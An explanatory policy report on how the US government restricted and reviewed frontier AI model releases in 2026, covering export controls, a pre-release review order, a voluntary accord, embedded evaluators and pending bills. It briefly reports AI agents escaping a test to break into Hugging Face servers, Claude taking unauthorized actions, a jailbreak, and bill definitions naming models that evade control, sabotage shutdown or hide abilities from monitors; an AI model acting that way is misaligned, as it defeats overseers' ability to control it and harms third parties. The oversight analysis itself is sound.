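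A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, and said that losing access had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Legion argued in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which a different statute protects from trade controls. The second argument is weaker because the Commerce Department had not relied on that statute.

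The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before the court had ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Legion had its model back, which left little for a judge to order, and courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over. They make an exception if the government has stopped voluntarily and could start again. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though officials had taken him off it, because they had not shown that they would never put him back. Legion could make the same argument. Kessler strengthened that argument in July when he reminded developers that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

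### Foreign staff, allies and other suppliers

The order first affected Anthropic's workforce. Many AI researchers in the United States are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them were probably best placed to fix the jailbreak. The June 26 letter exempted them for Mythos 5, two weeks into the dispute. A lasting control of this kind would make it hard for American developers to hire from abroad, which would damage the lead that export controls are meant to protect.

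Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can sort users by nationality, a future order would not have to shut out Americans. Officials would also find such an order easier to issue, because the American public would hardly notice it. But everyone who wanted to use a restricted model would have to prove their identity, and some foreigners would get in with borrowed or false documents.

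Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Britain's AISI was testing the models at the time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hampered allies' cyber capabilities. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and the European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory". The partial clearance on June 26 restored Mythos 5 only to organisations in the United States, so it did not help allied governments.

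Woodward and Rogoyski compare the likely response with the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no promise of continued access was fully credible. Frontier models would be harder to duplicate, because a navigation system is useful for decades, whereas a country that matched Fable 5 would have to start again within a year.

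Switching to someone else's model is easier. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, writes that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to turn to China. Both claims are plausible, but neither source gives figures that isolate the effect of the June order, and Chinese models were already gaining customers because they were cheap. A careful foreign buyer would probably keep using the best American models and have a second supplier ready, which would cost American companies less than a boycott.

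Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The case of Mythos 5 mostly supports their argument, because Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, became downloadable in November. A delay of a few months helps most if allies can use the restricted model to repair their systems in the meantime, but the June order also cut off allies' access to Mythos 5.

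### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, according to "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft would control overseas deployment of restricted models, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

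| | US rule, January 2025 | US letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Two named models | 23 AI technologies |
| Foreigners' remote use | Free | Licence needed | Free |
| Open models | Exempt | None involved | Exempt if already public, otherwise simpler licensing |
| Form | Published rule | Private letter | Published draft |

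China's draft is closer to the rule that the Trump administration abandoned than to the letter the administration sent. The draft and the rule both control copies of a model but not its use as a service. This suits a country whose companies want foreign customers, and it avoids the question of nationality that forced Anthropic to shut down its models. The draft would not stop a foreign attacker from using a Chinese model through an app.

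The licence exemption for open models covers only technology that is already public, through an open-source release or a scientific paper. Other open-source exports would still have to go through a procedure, though a simpler one. If that procedure applies to the first publication of a new model's weights, Beijing would gain a legal means of delaying the next Kimi model. "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until a final list takes effect.

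Countries that rely on Chinese open models in case the United States restricts access to its own therefore also depend on Chinese policy. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that China might restrict future models if someone used a Chinese one to attack Chinese interests. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but a model several generations old offers poor protection against attackers with newer ones.

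## Voluntary review that came to work like a licence, April–December 2026

The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Ten days before they began, President Trump had set up a scheme for reviewing models before release, which was still in place in December. No law requires developers to take part, but within a month OpenAI was limiting a finished model to a few customers while it waited for officials to agree to a wider launch.

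### CAISI's testing agreements

American officials were already testing frontier models under agreements with developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part.

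These agreements give CAISI access but no authority. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer can still launch the model. Britain's AISI is in much the same position, though the US government has more ways than Britain's to put pressure on an American company.

CAISI is also small and unsettled. In May it had a new director, Chris Fall. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which calls the division "tiny". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop issuing public assessments. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, so any such instruction must have allowed exceptions, perhaps for Chinese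 models.

The White House has meanwhile taken a larger part in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI in about April. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. (CAISI had by then become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI.)

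Closer supervision by Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices may speed up coordination, but it makes the test results less persuasive. Those offices have a stake in what happens after the tests because they also ask companies to delay releases, and a company or a congressional committee has more reason to trust a finding from testers with no such stake.

### What the June order says

The administration created the review scheme with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it, while the signed order allows 30. Some people in the industry wanted 14. Sean Cooksey of BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, considers the two versions otherwise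 much the same, and notes that companies still fear a voluntary system will become mandatory.

Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to build the scheme. It works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
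2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

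The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model would not become a covered model because it was unusually good at biology or tended to escape from tests.

The 30 days also end when trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they can have it before the public does. If the government takes its full 30 days and partners then have the model to themselves for two weeks, the public gets it after 44 days. That is more than a third of the roughly four months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Under the May draft, the same sequence would have taken 104 days. A developer can lose less time by giving officials access to the model while it is still doing its own safety tests.

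The section's final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section, so it did not affect the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed ten days later under a different law. A later provision states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue on the basis of the clause.

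### The GPT-5.6 preview

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on June 24 that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to conversations with Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

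OpenAI began the preview on June 26 and said it had told the government who was taking part. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch, and called the change "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

The wait lasted only 12 days. However, the agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, so officials were limiting a release before the framework's rules existed. Nobody outside the talks knows what the officials checked during the wait, or what result would have led them to refuse.

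Officials then took more control over who gets a model early. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had done the same for Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity partners. In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies are meant to find and fix software flaws together. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites anonymous sources who said that the White House would use Gold Eagle to decide which companies could have new models, and that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. If they are right, the government has gone beyond the order, which describes a joint choice of partners.

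About 100 organisations had such access by early August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for joining them. A bank that can search its own systems with the best model for two weeks is safer than a rival that has to wait. Large companies are also better able to lobby for access than a university or a small software firm.

### A framework that stayed secret

The White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. He notes in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.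 A restriction on sharing would matter to AISI, which depends on developers' goodwill for its own early access.

Some secrecy is justified, because if the benchmark's tasks were public, a developer could train a model to fail them, and the tasks might teach people how to attack real systems. De Mooy accepts this, and agrees that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle. But the government has for decades published clear thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise tell developers, before they finish training a model, which kinds of ability will trigger a review.

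De Mooy also wants written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, yearly statistics and a firm deadline, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. The deadline would change the most. The order currently limits the government's early access to 30 days but does not set a point after which a company can safely stop waiting.

### What stands behind a request

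A developer is free to refuse the government, but it has to consider how the government might respond. By late June there were two examples, both involving Anthropic. One was the export-control letter, which took the company's best products off the market within hours. Anthropic's models were still restricted when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

The other example began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025 with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following sequence from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on February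 24 and set a deadline of February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

The label bars Claude from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for the department. It does not stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else, though a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of military projects.

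The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law on government supply-chain security, and the majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk of the kind the law covers.

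On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). That forecast relies on only three cases and leaves out every case that the full court declined to take.

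The Pentagon objected in this dispute that Anthropic allowed too little, not that it had released a dangerous model. The Commerce Department's objection in June was the opposite, that Anthropic had released too much. Even so, the dispute showed developers with government customers that officials were ready to use procurement law against a company that rejected their terms. If the September ruling stands, officials can do so more easily. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

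### Is it a licence?

A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve companies' releases. The official said that testing and meetings are voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with ...".

Critics from the left, the right and the libertarian camp disagree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime on the day OpenAI began its preview. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence.

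Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Secrecy makes abuse easy, since officials could give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead. Conner still thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

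Londoño, who also opposes formal approval, considers the scheme worse than the FDA's. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within powers that Congress has defined. Anthropic said it had worked with officials on testing before its June release and had received assurances, but the controls came anyway. If that account is right, even a company that cooperates cannot be sure that the review is over.

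For OpenAI, the review of GPT-5.6 worked like a licence, as critics say, although the White House is right that the law didn't require anyone's permission to launch. OpenAI dropped its launch plan when officials asked, and opened the model to everyone only after they had agreed. The evidence is still limited, since it comes mostly from one release and a delay of less than two weeks. OpenAI may also have agreed partly because a short preview was a small burden and good relations with the government mattered more. No developer has publicly refused such a request, so nobody knows what the consequences would be.

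### The September accord

The administration's next step was to have companies supervise themselves. On September 29, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and should prevent it from hacking into other systems.
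- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord goes further than the June order. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and its controls apply throughout training and use, not only in the weeks before a release. But it creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a fault. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text acknowledges that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies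 to accept responsibility for safety.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date.

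These deadlines are for setup. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too strict.

The task force's membership may put more pressure on companies to keep their promises than the wording does, because a company that missed a voluntary deadline would have to explain itself to officials who have other powers over it. The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official.

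### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond the accord by letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

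OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026).

Outside testers have always seen only the model they receive, a problem that giving them an employee's access partly solves. Someone with that access can learn whether the company runs the monitoring it describes, or whether staff raised concerns that never reached the published report. Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, can only report problems to the company and, after any redactions, to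 the public.

### Who can stop a release

| Who | What they can do | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test models that developers submit | No |
| NSA director | Designate a covered frontier model | No |
| White House offices | Ask for a delay and influence the list of partners | Only if the developer agrees |
| Commerce Department | Require an export licence overnight | In effect yes for a hosted model, on doubtful legal grounds |
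| Defense Department | Bar a model from its own systems and its contractors' military work | No |
| Outside auditors and embedded assessors | Inspect and report | No |
| The developer's board and managers | Decide when to launch | Yes |

Only the developer has a clear right to stop a release. The government's one forceful tool is an export-control letter, which works badly as a threat in mild cases because taking a product away from customers worldwide is out of proportion to a modest concern. A request backed by that threat is more convenient for officials, because they get the delay without having to show that the letter would have been lawful.

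### When companies pause by themselves

Developers have also slowed down without a public request from the government. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the start of September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. OpenAI was also slowing some training and releases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune this was a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

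Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

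Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a model whose median estimate is that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress that feeds into the next model is not lost.

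Anthropic may lose customers and some of its lead from a six-week delay even if the field as a whole hardly slows down. The estimate of the slowdown also leaves out any security improvements made during the delay, and a model whose weights are harder to steal is safer whenever it arrives. But the delay gives society little extra time. The 14-day wait would give it more, because it would apply to one model after another. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

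Outsiders cannot easily check a pause in pretraining either. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on the later phases, as it would have done anyway. METR's staff inside the company may be able to find out. A pause in general release is easier to observe, but the company can still use the model internally, and it can end a self-imposed pause whenever it likes.

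Amodei does not want companies to keep making such decisions indefinitely. In his essay, he asks for a government power to block both the public release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports this power, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to weigh their own risks in the public interest. But he expects contested judgement calls under any procedure, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

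## Bills that would put release control into law, June–December 2026

Several bills on frontier models were already pending in Congress when Amodei asked in November for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The most detailed bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days before a judge could examine the evidence. None had passed by early December, and all will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

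### The proposals and where they stand

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, introduced a testing bill in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models and would fine companies that do not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A year later the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

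In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Its 269 pages also cover jobs, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The part on frontier models would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an outside audit, and would protect whistleblowers. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours, and industry, civil society and labour groups also objected.

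On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
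| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Senator Mark Warner | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and Trahan | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senator John Kennedy | Blocked in the Senate in mid-September |
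| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner and Senator Brian Schatz | Blocked in the Senate on September 29 |

Both blocked bills failed when their sponsors asked the Senate to pass them by unanimous consent, which skips committee work and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers Kennedy's attempt. An objection stops this shortcut but gives little indication of how many senators would vote for the bill.

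### What the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a significant and foreseeable danger that a frontier model will play a real part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available.
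- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other sources are AI models. This sensibly addresses a weakness of assessing marginal risk, which is that each new release can become the baseline for the next. The bill is less clear about help with weapons, so a developer could argue that anything a downloadable Chinese model can do is already publicly available.

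The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The commerce secretary could not use the bill to suspend a model trained with less computation, even if it proved dangerous. Warner's July bill avoids this problem by covering any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). That definition would include a dangerous model trained with little computation, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model was covered.

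### Private assessors with a government licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer qualifies if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The organisation would examine the developer's safety framework, monitoring and precautions, including those for internal use, and report at least every six months.

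Under the assessor's standard, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would refuse a 1 percent chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits. The benefits and the risk are also hard to estimate, and the developer knows most about both.

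An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but cannot itself stop the release. The Foundation for American Innovation has similarly proposed private auditors certified by the government. Private organisations can pay staff more than a government office can, and can grow with the industry. The drawback is that the developer chooses and pays its own assessor. The bill's safeguards are conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence. But the bill also shields assessors from almost all lawsuits over disasters, so losing the licence is nearly the only penalty for a careless assessor.

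If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first compulsory assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take clients.

### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power needs no new rules, so it could apply at once. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in the following steps:

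1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the secretary finds in writing that there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. It has to show the developer the information it relied on, and it bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
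3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order that gives written reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

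The bill is a large improvement on the letter Anthropic received in June, which gave no reasons for the controls and no criteria for lifting them. The Atlantic Council had asked for written findings, prompt notice to Congress and an expiry date, and the bill includes a version of each.

The June controls lasted only 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A suspension as short as June's would therefore normally end before any judge had considered the evidence for it, and the secretary could avoid that review entirely by letting the order lapse. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though Congress would get a copy of each within three days.

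That delay could raise a First Amendment problem if an order stopped a developer from publishing code or weights. In Freedman v. Maryland, the Supreme Court required film censors to provide prompt access to a judge, and a hearing run by the department that issued the order is a poor substitute for that access.

The standard for an order is also looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the catastrophe itself is not near. Read literally, this definition could cover any model on the market with a foreseeable and material chance of causing a catastrophe, though a court might give "imminent" more weight. The secretary must apply the department's published testing methods before making a final order, but if the department has published none, it could suspend a model without a formal technical assessment.

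Amodei's June 2026 proposal was stricter than the FRONTIER Act on this point, because the government could block a deployment only after a third party had assessed the model. Under the bill, an assessor's warning can prompt an order, but the secretary can also issue an order without a warning. Conner, of the Center for American Progress, suggested a temporary power with disclosure and court review. The bill follows that model fairly closely, except that court review comes late.

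### Closing the other routes

One clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action with that "purpose or effect". The clause is the bill's most direct response to the events of June because it would cover both the improvised use of export controls and informal pressure.

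Officials could still avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The June letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite espionage rather than catastrophe as the concern. The clause also would not protect models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that agrees to an informal request for a delay because it wants good relations with the government is unlikely to sue over it. But the clause would strengthen the company's position in private talks, because its lawyers could point to a procedure that officials had not followed.

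### A kill switch that waits for an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, but only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its abilities from monitors or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

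| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Computing cost above $100 million, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology the year before |
| Who tests | The developer, plus a licensed private assessor for the largest companies | No test before release |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary |
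| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The secretary's determination |
| Time limit on an order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None |
| Appeal to a court | After a final order | At once, and within 60 days |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day |
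| State law | Displaces rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Leaves AI laws in place |

Under the bill, officials can act only after an incident. They then have better evidence, and it is harder for them to punish a company on a pretext, but they cannot stop a release that tests have shown to be dangerous. The bill suits hosted models whose agents misbehave, but it does nothing about published weights.

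The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could therefore argue that the July break-in at Hugging Face did not count, because the agents escaped during a test. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of any structured test. Congress could settle this in advance by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it would make a developer report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.

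### Warner's bill and the limits of a deadline

Warner asked the Senate on September 29 to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) identifies it as the bill that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked that day. Senator Andy Kim spoke in favour of it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also need safety plans and would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

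Warner's July bill would set a shorter period before release and have the National Security Agency test models instead. Developers would have to give the agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

A rule that requires developers to hand over a model and wait before release is easy to enforce, because anyone can check whether they waited. It guarantees time for testing but doesn't ensure that anyone tests the model. If the tester cannot block a release and the developer may launch once the period ends, the rule's effect depends on the tester's staff.

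Suppose five developers each release six models a year and may launch each one 30 days after handing it over for review. If a full review takes one team all 30 days, the 30 reviews a year would keep about two and a half teams busy on average. Three teams would be enough if models arrived at even intervals, but they don't. Any model that arrives while all three teams are busy will launch before its review is finished.

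| Review teams | Models launched without a full review |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 7% |

The real figures would probably be worse, because developers often time their launches to compete with one another. A small agency like CAISI could divide its staff among all the models, but it would then review each one less thoroughly.

Without the deadline, models that would have gone unreviewed would instead be delayed. Two teams can finish about 24 reviews a year, so after a year about six models would be waiting, and the newest would wait nearly three months for its review to begin. That delay would use up most of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, and a developer would reasonably object to losing it because Congress had provided too few testers.

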